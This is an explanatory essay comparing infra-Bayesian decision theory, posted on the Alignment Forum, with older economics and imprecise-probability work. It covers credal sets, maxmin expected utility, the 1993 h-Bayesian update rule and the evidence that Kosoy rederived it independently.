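# Citation gaps and reinvention between Alignment Forum theory and academic decision science

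## What are the two bodies of work, and what counts as a citation gap?

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, meaning systems that hold beliefs, pursue goals and choose actions. Its researchers want to help solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers and users intend. They publish much of their work on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some of their results have older counterparts in economics, statistics, operations research and learning theory, which they do not always mention in their posts. Distinguishing what they rediscovered, borrowed and added takes some care, partly because these academic fields have often missed each other's work too.

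In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. It studies something in the real world, but the daily work consists of reading mathematics books and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair sees no role for experiments, since the powerful agents it studies do not exist yet. The closest equivalent is checking ideas with other researchers or searching for papers that have already developed them. So at least one practitioner treats searching for earlier work as part of the research. Within AI safety, forum posts count as research output. For example, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey, went through all Alignment Forum posts alongside the preprints on alignment.

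The main case for comparison is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began posting in 2020. Kosoy came to alignment research from a long career in software engineering. By the time of her interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), she was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long supported agent foundations research. Appel posts as Diffractor, so the founding text, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, is credited to Diffractor and Vanessa. Its notation is now obsolete, and Kosoy and Appel refer newcomers to Gelb (2025), *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, instead.

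Four academic fields overlap with this work. Economists of ambiguity study choice when the probabilities are unknown. Statisticians and philosophers who work on imprecise probability replace single probabilities with sets or intervals. Operations researchers who work on robust optimization look for the decision that does best against the worst case in a specified set. Learning theorists prove guarantees about how well an algorithm performs as data come in. "Decision science" is a convenient label for all four.

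### Beliefs without a single probability

Suppose an agent must choose an action a without knowing the state s of the world, and let r(a, s) be the reward that results. A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, a probability distribution p over the states that expresses its beliefs before any evidence arrives. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward:

choose a to maximise E_p(r(a, s)) = Σ_s p(s) · r(a, s)

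According to Gilboa and Marinacci's survey of the alternatives, *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2011), economists have held to this recipe more firmly than statisticians or computer scientists have. Dissent goes back at least to 1921, when Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the probabilities or can calculate them, from uncertainty, where they can do neither. Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Under Knightian uncertainty, which economists also call ambiguity, the agent cannot single out one p and can say at most that p ∈ C for some set C with more than one member.

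A credal set is such a C that is nonempty, closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (whenever it contains p and q, it also contains every mixture λp + (1−λ)q with λ between 0 and 1). Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis in computer science, notes that replacing any set of distributions by its closed convex hull leaves the worst-case value of every action unchanged, so these requirements don't affect an agent that looks only at worst cases. Adding mixtures can't lower the worst case because the expected value under a mixture is an average of the expected values under the distributions being mixed, and so is at least as high as the lowest of them.

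The lower expectation of a quantity f is its smallest expected value over the credal set:

lower expectation of f = min_{p∈C} E_p(f)

Maximin expected utility is the rule that picks the action whose reward has the highest lower expectation:

choose a to maximise min_{p∈C} E_p(r(a, s))

When C contains a single distribution, the minimum has nothing to range over and the Bayesian rule returns.

### The Ellsberg urn

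Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment shows why the extra generality is useful. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour comes out. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within an urn, but many would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know.

Let q be the chance of red in the unknown urn, and suppose the agent's credal set allows any q between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on red has expected value $100q, which is lowest at q = 0.4, so its lower expectation is $40. A bet on black has expected value $100(1−q), which is lowest at q = 0.6, so its lower expectation is also $40. Each bet on the known urn is worth $50. An agent following maximin therefore prefers to bet on the known urn, whatever the colour.

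No single prior produces these numbers, because under any one value of q the two bets on the unknown urn are worth a total of 100q + 100(1−q) = $100, and here they total $80. The total is lower because the worst cases for red and black are at opposite ends of the interval.

A Bayesian can reply that if you flip a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, your chance of winning is one half for every q, so the unknown urn is as good as the known one. Gilboa and Marinacci accept the arithmetic but deny that it generalises. The urn bet is symmetrical, but a four-degree rise in global temperature and the absence of one are not, so a coin flip can't turn a bet on the climate into a fair gamble. Some experiments cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also found Ellsberg's pattern to be less common than textbook accounts suggest.

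The width of the interval poses a more awkward problem. If someone knows nothing about the urn, the set of probabilities that matches their information runs from 0 to 1. Under the maximin rule, the bet is then worth nothing, less than a bet on an urn with one winning ball in a hundred. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, considers an agent who avoids this by using a narrower range, from 0.4 to 0.6. That agent may have more information or may just tolerate uncertainty better, and the maximin rule can't distinguish the two. Hill worries that the set then mixes belief with taste, which a Bayesian keeps separate as probability and utility.

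### The theorem of 1989

What sort of preferences lead to maximin? Gilboa and Schmeidler answered in a 1989 paper on maxmin expected utility (economists write "maxmin"; the rule is the same). The objects of choice in their set-up are acts, each of which assigns a lottery over outcomes to every state of the world. Some of their axioms are standard. Preferences rank all acts consistently, they have no sudden jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Two further axioms do the distinctive work:

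- Certainty-independence: if the agent prefers f to g, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an act that yields the same lottery in every state.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

The theorem is an equivalence. Preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed and convex set C of probability measures such that the agent weakly prefers f to g if and only if

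min_{P∈C} E_P(u(f)) ≥ min_{P∈C} E_P(u(g))

If the agent also strictly prefers some act to another, then C is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of its unit and zero point.

The unknown urn shows where this departs from the Bayesian axioms. If utility is linear in money, the bets on red and on black are worth $40 each, so the agent is indifferent between them. The classical independence axiom requires the agent to stay indifferent when both bets are mixed in the same proportions with any act. Mixing each half and half with the bet on black leaves black unchanged and turns red into the coin flip, so the axiom requires the coin flip to be worth $40 too. But it is worth $50, because the bet on black hedges the bet on red. A constant act cannot hedge anything, so Gilboa and Schmeidler kept independence only for mixtures with constant acts. Under the full axiom, C shrinks to a single prior.

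The rule predates the theorem by decades. Gilboa and Marinacci trace it to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, then to Cedric Smith in 1961, Isaac Levi in 1974 and 1980, and Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin in 1982. The 1989 contribution was to characterise the rule by axioms. This genealogy is loose about Levi, because Hill associates him with a different rule, E-admissibility, which accepts any act that is best under at least one member of the set.

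### Credal sets under several names

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* sketches the long history of the idea that belief need not be a single number. Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared. The statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities belong only to an interval of values. From 1974 onwards, the philosopher Levi built a theory of rational belief around sets of probability functions, and the term "credal set" is his. He wanted the sets to be convex because, if someone is torn between p and q, every weighted average of the two is a possible resolution of the conflict, and suspending judgement means ruling none of them out. This reason for convexity does not involve minima.

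Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) combined this and several other lines of work into a general theory of statistics, and did much to establish "imprecise probability" as the name of the field. A research community formed around it, which has held its own conferences since 1999 and has had a society since 2002.

Other fields use their own terms. According to Hill, philosophers write about "credal sets", statisticians about "imprecise probabilities" and economists about "multiple priors". Robust statisticians call the maximin rule "Γ-maximin", and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the set a "representor". Someone who searches for one of these terms can easily miss the papers that use another. Researchers in these fields also use the sets for different purposes. Gilboa and Marinacci acknowledge the imprecise-probability literature but set most of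 it aside in a sentence because, they say, it does not address decisions.

### Why alignment theorists want unrealizable learning

Alignment theorists came to use sets of distributions for a different reason. Learning theory often assumes realizability, which means that the true environment e is one of the learner's hypotheses (e ∈ H). Under this assumption, a learner may eventually act as if it had known e all along. Diffractor and Vanessa argue that the assumption must fail for an advanced AI system because its environment is the whole world, including the system itself and possibly other agents that are even more complex. No hypothesis that the learner can feasibly compute describes all of that exactly.

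In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give an example in which Alice and Bob play a known game, and each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may itself lie outside H, and if Bob adopts one that does, Alice's assumption is false. The "grain of truth" problem is to find a general and natural class that contains a strategy for learning to do well against all its members. It remains open despite partial progress. A Bayesian whose hypotheses exclude the truth still computes a posterior, but the posterior can be confidently wrong, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

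Learning theorists usually respond with agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and ensure only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. Such guarantees are hard to get once the learner's actions affect what happens next. Infra-Bayesianism instead lets each hypothesis describe only part of the world. Diffractor and Vanessa's simplest example is the hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is 0. It corresponds to the closed, convex set of all probability distributions over sequences with that property, and it leaves the remaining bits to Knightian uncertainty. The learner still needs one of its partial descriptions to be true, which is a weaker form of realizability.

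Economists have a related complaint about priors. Gilboa and Marinacci object that economic theory requires a prior over a state space that settles everything of possible relevance from the beginning of time, and that any choice of prior is arbitrary. They see too many available priors and no basis for choosing among them, whereas the alignment theorists worry that every prior the agent can compute leaves out the truth. The same mathematical object can be used to address both complaints, but the difference between them helps explain why economists mostly proved theorems about which preferences a rule expresses, while Kosoy and her co-authors looked for guarantees about learning.

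Those guarantees concern regret, the reward a learner loses relative to some benchmark. Over T rounds,

regret = T · V − E(r_1 + … + r_T)

where r_t is the reward in round t and V is the benchmark reward per round. In the standard problem with fixed chances, V is the expected reward of the best option in the true environment. Kosoy and Pathak set V to the maximin value of the true hypothesis, that is, the most the learner could guarantee per round if it knew the right credal set but not what nature would choose from it.

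The choice of benchmark can change the sign of the regret. Suppose an agent can bet on the unknown urn for 100 rounds, with replacement, and the chance of red is 0.55 throughout. If it bets on black every time, it expects to earn $4,500. Its regret against the best bet, red, is $5,500 − $4,500 = $1,000. Its regret against the maximin value of $40 a round, with coin flips excluded, is $4,000 − $4,500 = −$500, so it beats that benchmark despite always betting on the less likely colour.

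### Five relations between a new result and an old one

A citation gap exists when a text uses or restates a result without naming an earlier source that contains it. The gap is a fact about the text and does not show why the citation is missing. Five relations between a forum result and an older one each need their own evidence.

| Relation | What it means | Evidence that would establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
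| Missing citation | A text uses or restates an older result and names no source for it | The text with its links and bibliography, set beside a dated earlier source |
| Independent rederivation | The authors reached the result without knowing the older one | Authors' statements, or drafts and posts that record their route |
| Belated citation | The authors name the older source only in a later text | Dated texts by the same authors, read in order |
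| Translation | The result is the older one in new terms | A proof that the two statements are equivalent |
| Extension | The result covers the older one and something more | A proof that the older one is a special case, plus a case it does not reach |

More than one of these can apply to the same case. Missing and belated citations can be checked in the written record, while independent rederivation depends on what somebody knew. The remaining two are mathematical questions that anyone can check without asking the authors.

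The credal set is a good test case. Diffractor and Vanessa state at the outset that they build on "imprecise probability", and they define a hypothesis as a closed convex set of distributions. This is a credal set, but their introduction does not use the term or mention Levi, Walley, Gilboa or Schmeidler. By 2024 Kosoy was using the term "credal set", giving "non-unique prior" as another name and pointing to a classical paper under that name. Kosoy and Pathak credit both Levi and Walley, and cite a derivation of maximin from axioms on preferences. In these texts the citation came late, though a post from the years between could contain an earlier one.

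The introduction doesn't establish whether it was also an independent rederivation. It traces the work to Kosoy's earlier posts on "incomplete models", which grew out of the problem of predicting sequences. It also reports a literature search, but the search was for learning results without realizability, so it is little evidence of whether the authors knew the economics. The opening mention of imprecise probability suggests they were not completely ignorant of the field, but doesn't show which theorems they had read.

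Dates help distinguish independent discovery from borrowing only when the gap between two works is very short or very long. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defined subjective probability through willingness to bet in work from 1926 and 1931, and the short interval makes independent discovery easy to believe. The first infra-Bayesian posts appeared thirty-one years after the 1989 theorem, so their authors had ample time to learn of the result, directly or indirectly, but the gap is no evidence that they did.

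Kosoy gives a clear example of translation when she observes that decision-making with a credal set has the structure of a two-player zero-sum game. The agent picks an action, an opponent picks the distribution in C that is worst for the agent, and the agent maximises the same expression in both settings. Only the interpretation differs, because with a credal set the opponent represents the agent's caution and need not be a real adversary.

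Kosoy and Pathak prove that their robust bandit is an extension of the stochastic linear bandit, a standard problem of repeated choice in which each option is a vector x with average reward θ·x for some unknown θ. In a robust bandit, every option has a credal set of outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak convert the linear bandit into a robust one by letting each hypothesis contain all reward distributions with mean θ·x. The worst-case value of x is then also θ·x, so any learner for the robust bandit solves the linear one with the same regret. The robust bandit also allows hypotheses that leave the average reward undetermined, which the linear bandit cannot express. Infra-Bayesian beliefs extend credal sets in a similar way. Their elements are a-measures, written (λμ, b), which assign f the value λE_μ(f) + b and reduce to ordinary expectations when λ = 1 and b = 0. Diffractor and Vanessa added the extra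 terms so that agents could update their beliefs consistently, a problem economists had also worked on.

A missing citation alone doesn't show that a writer was ignorant of a source or copied it. Writers leave out sources they regard as common property; hardly anyone who computes an expected value cites Christiaan Huygens, who proposed the method in 1657. They may also have met an idea in conversation, or under a name that didn't lead them to a paper. Forum posts also have no referee to ask for references. Showing ignorance would take a statement from the writers, or signs that they did work the source would have spared them. Showing copying would take evidence that they had seen the source, along with a shared peculiarity, such as odd notation or an error, that two people would be unlikely to produce separately. A citation is also only weak evidence that a writer engaged with the source.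 The historical appendix in the Stanford Encyclopedia criticizes some philosophers for doing no more than citing Walley in a footnote.

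## Did infra-Bayesianism rediscover an update rule that economists already had?

It did. In 2020 Diffractor and Vanessa wanted agents with credal sets to revise their beliefs without abandoning their earlier plans, and did this by attaching two numbers to each distribution in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, had already described the same revision in terms of preferences, as one of a large family of rules. But they recommended a different rule from that family, and economists still disagree about whether anyone should want a rule of this kind.

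### How a new observation can undo a plan

An agent is dynamically consistent if, after new information arrives, it still prefers the plan it made in advance. An agent with a single prior gets this from Bayes' rule. Diffractor and Vanessa use a fair coin to show how an agent with a credal set can lose it. The agent sees the coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It is in one of two environments and attaches no probability to either:

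- COPY pays 1 if the agent names the side that came up, and 0 otherwise.
- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 after tails, whatever the agent says. After heads it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

When the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The remaining question is what the agent should say when the coin shows heads.

| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
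| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Heads" on heads, "tails" on tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" on both | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Maximin picks "tails" on both. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent applies Bayes' rule separately to each environment. Economists call this full Bayesian, or prior-by-prior, updating. Heads had a probability of one half in both environments, so the agent drops neither. Saying "heads" yields 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" yields 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent is now indifferent between two actions that it valued at 0.25 and 0.5 before updating.

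A tie may seem harmless, since the agent could break it in favour of the old plan. But if the agent can randomise, the tie becomes an outright reversal. Let p be the probability that it says "heads" after heads. In advance, the plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5p in COPY and 0.75 − 0.5p in REVERSE HEADS, so the best guarantee is 0.625, at p = 0.25. After updating, the agent compares p with 1 − p and chooses p = 0.5, which lowers the guarantee of the whole plan to 0.5. (Diffractor and Vanessa work with deterministic policies, partly because an agent may not have a source of randomness that its environment can't read or bias.)

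In the AXRP interview, Kosoy explained to the host, Filan, why naive updating fails. The best plan often hedges to avoid doing too badly in any branch. An agent that updates naively ignores the other branches, so it no longer accounts for what it was hedging against.

In the coin example, the discarded branch is tails. The agent gets 0.5 from saying "tails" there in COPY (a reward of 1 with probability one half) and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS (a reward of 0.5 with probability one half). If it adds these amounts back after seeing heads, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, which guarantees 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, which guarantees 0.5 and restores the original ranking.

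### Carrying the excluded branch along

A probability distribution has no place to store the expected utility of branches that did not happen. An a-measure (λμ, b) stores it in an offset b ≥ 0, alongside a probability distribution μ scaled by λ ≥ 0, and values a reward function f at λE_μ(f) + b. In Kosoy's explanation to Filan, b keeps track of that expected utility, and λ keeps track of how likely the agent was to end up in the branch that did happen.

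An infradistribution Ψ is a set of a-measures, evaluated by its least favourable member:

lower expectation of f = inf λE_μ(f) + b, over all (λμ, b) in Ψ

The full definition adds technical conditions such as convexity and a normalisation under which a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, the result is an ordinary credal set, which Kosoy and Appel call a crisp infradistribution.

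Now let L equal 1 on the histories that fit an observation and 0 on the rest, and let g be the return that the agent's plan yields on each history. Aryal and colleagues write the core of the update as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

where μ(·) stands for expected value under μ. On the coin example it goes as follows.

1. **Restrict.** The agent deletes the histories in which the coin landed tails and leaves the others as they were. Each environment now has a scale of 0.5.
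2. **Move the excluded value into the offset.** COPY gets an offset of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS an offset of 0.25.
3. **Renormalise.** A constant reward of 0 after heads now has a lower expectation of 0.25, and a constant reward of 1 has a lower expectation of 0.75. The agent subtracts 0.25 from every value and divides by 0.5. COPY ends up with scale 1 and offset 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS with scale 1 and offset 0.

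After the third step, "heads" is worth 0 and "tails" is worth 0.5. Renormalising changes the values but preserves the ranking of the actions, because it applies the same increasing linear function to every action's value.

With a single distribution, this procedure reduces to Bayes' rule, because the only offset adds the same amount to every action and renormalising removes it. With several distributions, the offsets can differ, and subtracting a common amount can't remove them all. In the coin example, COPY keeps a lead of 0.5, which breaks the tie.

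The offset depends on the agent's plan as well as its beliefs. Diffractor and Vanessa consider an agent that has foolishly committed to saying "heads" on tails. This commitment secures 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After seeing heads, the agent guarantees 0.25 by saying "heads" and 0 by saying "tails", so "heads" is now the better answer. Two agents that start with the same credal set can therefore see the same result and rightly act differently, because their plans for the other result differ.

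### The rule in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*

Gilboa and Schmeidler approached the problem through preferences. Suppose an agent learns that event E has happened and must choose between acts f and g. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, explains how they derived the new preference from the old one. Choose some third act h, let it fix what happens outside E, and consult the original ranking:

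f is at least as good as g given E if and only if (f on E, h outside E) is at least as good as (g on E, h outside E)

Under expected utility, the choice of h makes no difference. By Savage's sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same payoffs outside E, those payoffs can't affect which act is better. Under maximin, the choice of h can matter, because the payoffs outside E influence which prior is worst. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore defined an update rule for each h and called these rules h-Bayesian.

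In the coin example, each combination of environment and coin side counts as a state of the world, and h is what the agent's plan pays on tails: 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case of the combined act is then 0.25 with "heads" on heads and 0.5 with "tails" on heads. The infra-Bayesian agent reaches the same values after its second step.

The match isn't a coincidence. For any prior p, the expected value of a combined act is

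E_p(f · 1_E) + E_p(h · 1_not-E)

where 1_E equals 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. The first term is the restricted measure applied to f, and the second is the offset. Provided h is the agent's own plan, the two procedures compute the same sum for every prior and take the same minimum, so in settings where both apply the infra-Bayesian update is a translation of an h-Bayesian one.

That proviso matters because Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for a different h, the best available prize. The agent then reasons as if it would have received that prize had E not occurred. Pires reports that Gilboa and Schmeidler thought this disappointment suited a pessimist. With this h, the worst-case priors are those that gave E a high probability, so the rule amounts to maximum likelihood. The agent keeps only the priors that made the observation most probable and applies Bayes' rule to those. For preferences that also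 fit a model with non-additive probabilities, the rule coincides with the Dempster–Shafer rule, which was already well known in statistics.

On the coin example, the recommended rule fails:

| What the agent fills in outside the heads event | Value of "heads" | Value of "tails" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The payoffs of its own plan | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The best prize, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The worst prize, 0 | 0 | 0 |

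Any constant produces a tie, since both environments gave heads the same chance. Only payoffs that differ between the environments can recover the plan.

According to Wang (2003), the 1993 paper also contains a result that favours the two constant rows. Gilboa and Schmeidler worked partly with Choquet expected utility, a model in which probabilities need not be additive. For the agent's preferences to stay within that model after updating, h must yield either the highest or the lowest possible payoff. If the agent uses its own plan as h, its updated preferences will generally fall outside the model.

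So economists don't usually associate this paper with dynamically consistent updating. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* (2020) lists it among the works that give up dynamic consistency. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) also count maximum likelihood among the rules that lead agents to break their plans. They attribute the practice of filling in the chosen act to Mark Machina and a 1992 paper by Machina and Schmeidler. That paper would have been at least as natural a citation for the infra-Bayesian rule.

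### How the acknowledgement came about

Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy planned to write up Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models as one short post, but the mathematics turned out not to work, and they spent five months fixing it. Kosoy's earlier research on reinforcement learning included a way to update a single environment, but they "could find no good update rule for a set of environments". It isn't clear from this whether they had searched the literature for such a rule or had only tried to construct one.

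In the 2021 interview, Kosoy told Filan that she had drawn on imprecise probability, which she knew economists used, rather than inventing the theory from scratch. She said she hadn't read much about it when the idea came to her and had probably only vaguely heard of it. She already described the theory's main novelty as its connection to reinforcement learning. But she said that plain convex sets of distributions have no dynamically consistent update rule, and didn't mention that economists had worked on the problem.

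In a forum thread some time after April 2021, one participant described infra-Bayesianism to another as a repair to imprecise Bayesianism, saying that proponents of the latter had not come up with a good update rule. Kosoy replied that the correct rule does appear in the literature, in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper. She wrote that they treat beliefs as orderings of actions and don't use a-measures, but that the result is equivalent. She said her own formulation had some advantages, and again said the main novelty was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, and the consequences for decision theory.

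This is fairly good evidence of independent rederivation. Kosoy's account of how little she had read predates the correction, and the introduction reaches the offset from the coin example without visibly drawing on the economists' axioms. Diffractor credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, so her account covers most of the relevant work. It can't rule out that she picked up a hint along with the general idea of imprecise probability and later forgot it.

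The citation certainly came late, and few others have repeated it. Kosoy and Appel have edited their introduction since 2020, but it still doesn't mention the 1993 paper. When Aryal and colleagues introduce the update rule in 2026, they credit it to the 2020 forum posts.

Obscurity doesn't explain the gap. EconPapers, an index of economics research, counts 255 citations to Gilboa and Schmeidler's journal article, and they had also presented the work in 1992 at a conference on reasoning about knowledge, outside the usual economics venues. Vocabulary wasn't much of a barrier either, since Diffractor and Vanessa called the property they wanted "dynamic consistency", as economists do. Hanany and Klibanoff's article has the term in its abstract, appeared under a Creative Commons licence, and had been presented to the imprecise-probability community at its 2005 conference.

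### What the offsets add

If economists already had the update rule, a-measures may be only notation. An example from Hanany and Klibanoff helps to check this. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on black or red, and a correct bet pays 1. Let α be the probability of red, which lies between 1/4 and 5/12.

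The agent's plan should depend on what a yellow ball pays. If yellow pays nothing, black is the better bet, because it guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3 and red guarantees only 1/4. If yellow pays 1 whatever the bet, red is better. Red and yellow together make up exactly two thirds of the urn, so a bet on red guarantees 2/3, while a bet on black guarantees only 7/12. People typically make these choices in Ellsberg's problem.

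Once the agent hears "not yellow", the remaining bets look the same in either case. Under full Bayesian updating, the probability of black lies between 4/9 and 4/7, so black guarantees 4/9 and red guarantees 3/7. The agent therefore bets on black even when it had planned to bet on red. Under maximum likelihood, it keeps only α = 5/12, the value that made "not yellow" most probable. Red is then the better bet at 5/9, so the agent bets on red even when it had planned to bet on black. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its plan in both cases, because its offsets record what yellow would have paid.

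Hanany and Klibanoff fixed the problem differently. Their agent keeps ordinary distributions but updates only some of them, chosen so that its original plan stays optimal. It retains posteriors that give black a probability of at least 1/2 when yellow pays nothing, and at most 1/2 when yellow pays 1. They describe their rules as the first to reconcile Ellsberg-style choices with dynamic consistency for every event that all the priors give positive probability. That seems to conflict with Kosoy's claim that the correct rule dates from 1993.

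The conflict disappears because Hanany and Klibanoff require the updated preferences to be maximin preferences over plain distributions. They prove that no update rule that meets this requirement can be consistent unless it depends on which options were available as well as which one was chosen. They also prove that no such rule can preserve the agent's whole ranking of the available acts that agree with its plan outside the event. It can only ensure that the planned act remains optimal.

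The urn shows why. Take the case in which yellow pays 1, and consider a bet that pays x on black and y on red. In advance, its value under the prior α is

x/3 + 2/3 + α(y − 1)

The least favourable prior has the lowest α when y, the payoff on red, is above 1, the payoff on yellow, and the highest α when y is below 1. The switch therefore happens at y = 1. If the agent has only plain posteriors over black and red, the switch happens where y equals x, the payoff on black, and no set of posteriors can move it to y = 1. Giving each prior an offset of 2/3 − α keeps the switch at y = 1 and preserves the whole ranking.

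The mathematical advantage of a-measures is that they can describe an agent's preferences after it updates by the h-Bayesian rule with its own plan, which takes those preferences outside the maximin class. In the coin example, the updated agent values "tails" the same as a sure 0.5. If it mixes each half and half with a sure 0, the mixture with "tails" is still worth 0.5, but the sure amount falls to 0.25. This violates certainty-independence, one of the axioms behind the 1989 maxmin theorem.

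Economists had something close to this too. In *variational* preferences, an agent adds a separate cost to the expected utility under each distribution, then takes the minimum. An infradistribution whose scales all equal 1, such as the one at the end of the coin example, has this form, with the offset as the cost. Hanany and Klibanoff later studied dynamically consistent updating for these preferences in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*.

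The formalism also has practical advantages. An agent can update an infradistribution, get another infradistribution, and repeat, whereas an agent that followed the 1993 recipe literally would have to keep its original preferences and return to them after each observation. The core of the update is linear, so it creates no new corners in the set. This lets the program by Aryal and colleagues store only the corners, a finite list of a-measures, and update each one.

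Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Kosoy discusses with Filan, adds a reliable predictor called Omega, which flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Planning to pay is worth $499,950 on average, yet an agent that sees heads and ignores the other branch will refuse. Filling in the plan's payoffs outside the observed event doesn't help by itself, because if the $1 million on tails stays fixed while the agent compares paying with refusing, refusing still saves $100.

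Diffractor and Vanessa get round this with the Nirvana trick. The agent treats Omega's prediction as part of the unknown environment and assumes that it will receive infinite reward if it falsifies the prediction, so a false prediction is never the worst case. The worst case is then worth $499,950 if the agent pays, because Omega predicted payment, and $0 if it refuses, because Omega predicted refusal. So the agent pays, and it still prefers to pay after seeing heads, because the environment in which Omega predicted payment carries an offset of $500,000.

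With the prediction built into the state, the h-Bayesian rule gives the same answer. The model of the predictor is new, but the update is the old one, which supports Kosoy's own division of the credit. Kosoy mentions problems this trick can't capture, in which the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation with zero probability.

In the same forum reply, Kosoy doubted that a good update rule was necessary, because an agent can always choose a complete policy in advance and follow it. She thought that good learning algorithms mattered more in practice, and her early work on those pointed to a class of beliefs that is narrower than ordinary credal sets and has no offsets. The theory's learning results may therefore not need the part that economists had anticipated.

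### Whether agents should keep such plans

Kosoy called the 1993 rule "correct", which presupposes that dynamic consistency is worth having. Economists have never agreed on whether it is. Pires defends full Bayesian updating, the rule that fails in the coin example, and derives it from axioms. The distinctive axiom applies when the agent, given E, is indifferent between an act and a sure outcome. Before learning whether E happens, the agent should then also be indifferent between that sure outcome and a package that gives the act if E happens and the sure outcome if it doesn't. Pires also argues that a cautious agent should keep a prior until it is certain the prior is wrong, which counts against maximum likelihood.

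In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) keep both dynamic consistency and full Bayesian updating, and restrict the agent's beliefs instead. They assume consequentialism, which means that preferences after an observation ignore whatever the agent now knows to be impossible. Under this assumption, they prove that maximin preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set of priors is *rectangular* and the agent updates it prior by prior. A set is rectangular if combining one prior's beliefs about the next observation with other priors' beliefs about what follows each possible observation always produces a prior in the set.

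The coin example violates this condition. To make the set rectangular, one must add an environment that behaves like COPY after heads and like REVERSE HEADS after tails, along with the opposite combination. Both plans then guarantee 0.25, so the agent is indifferent between them beforehand as well as afterwards, and the inconsistency disappears. But the agent has lost the information that the environment in which "tails" fails after heads is also the one that pays well after tails. Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency can be limiting. If the set is already rectangular and all its members give the observation positive probability, the infra-Bayesian offsets don't change which action is best.

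Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, are more critical. They argue that theories which treat Ellsberg's choices as rational lack a useful notion of updating, so the "beliefs" in them have little to do with what economists normally mean by the word. They also argue that an agent in these theories may be sensitive to irrelevant sunk costs or prefer not to receive free information, which most economists would consider absurd.

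The examples above show both kinds of behaviour. An agent that updates naively on the coin and breaks the tie by saying "heads" is guaranteed 0.25 if it looks at the coin. It is guaranteed 0.5 if it refuses to look and always says "tails", so it should pay to stay ignorant. An infra-Bayesian agent has no such reason to avoid the coin. But at the urn, its choice between black and red depends on what a yellow ball would have paid, even though it knows that the ball isn't yellow. This is at least closely related to honouring sunk costs.

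Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that such implications reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Hanany and Klibanoff describe one of these trade-offs. Earlier theorems show that, under standard assumptions, an agent must follow expected utility and Bayes' rule if it has three properties: dynamic consistency, consequentialism, and caring only about which outcome results in each state of the world, not how the decision unfolds over time. Allowing Ellsberg's choices therefore requires giving up one of the three. Hanany and Klibanoff gave up consequentialism, as does the infra-Bayesian update.

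Most economists in this debate consider that a drawback, but Diffractor and Vanessa count it as a benefit because they set out to build agents that act as their earlier selves would have wanted, for example by paying Omega $100 after the coin has landed heads. They list dynamic consistency among their starting requirements and don't defend it against the economists' objections, so an economist who rejects those requirements has little reason to prefer their rule.

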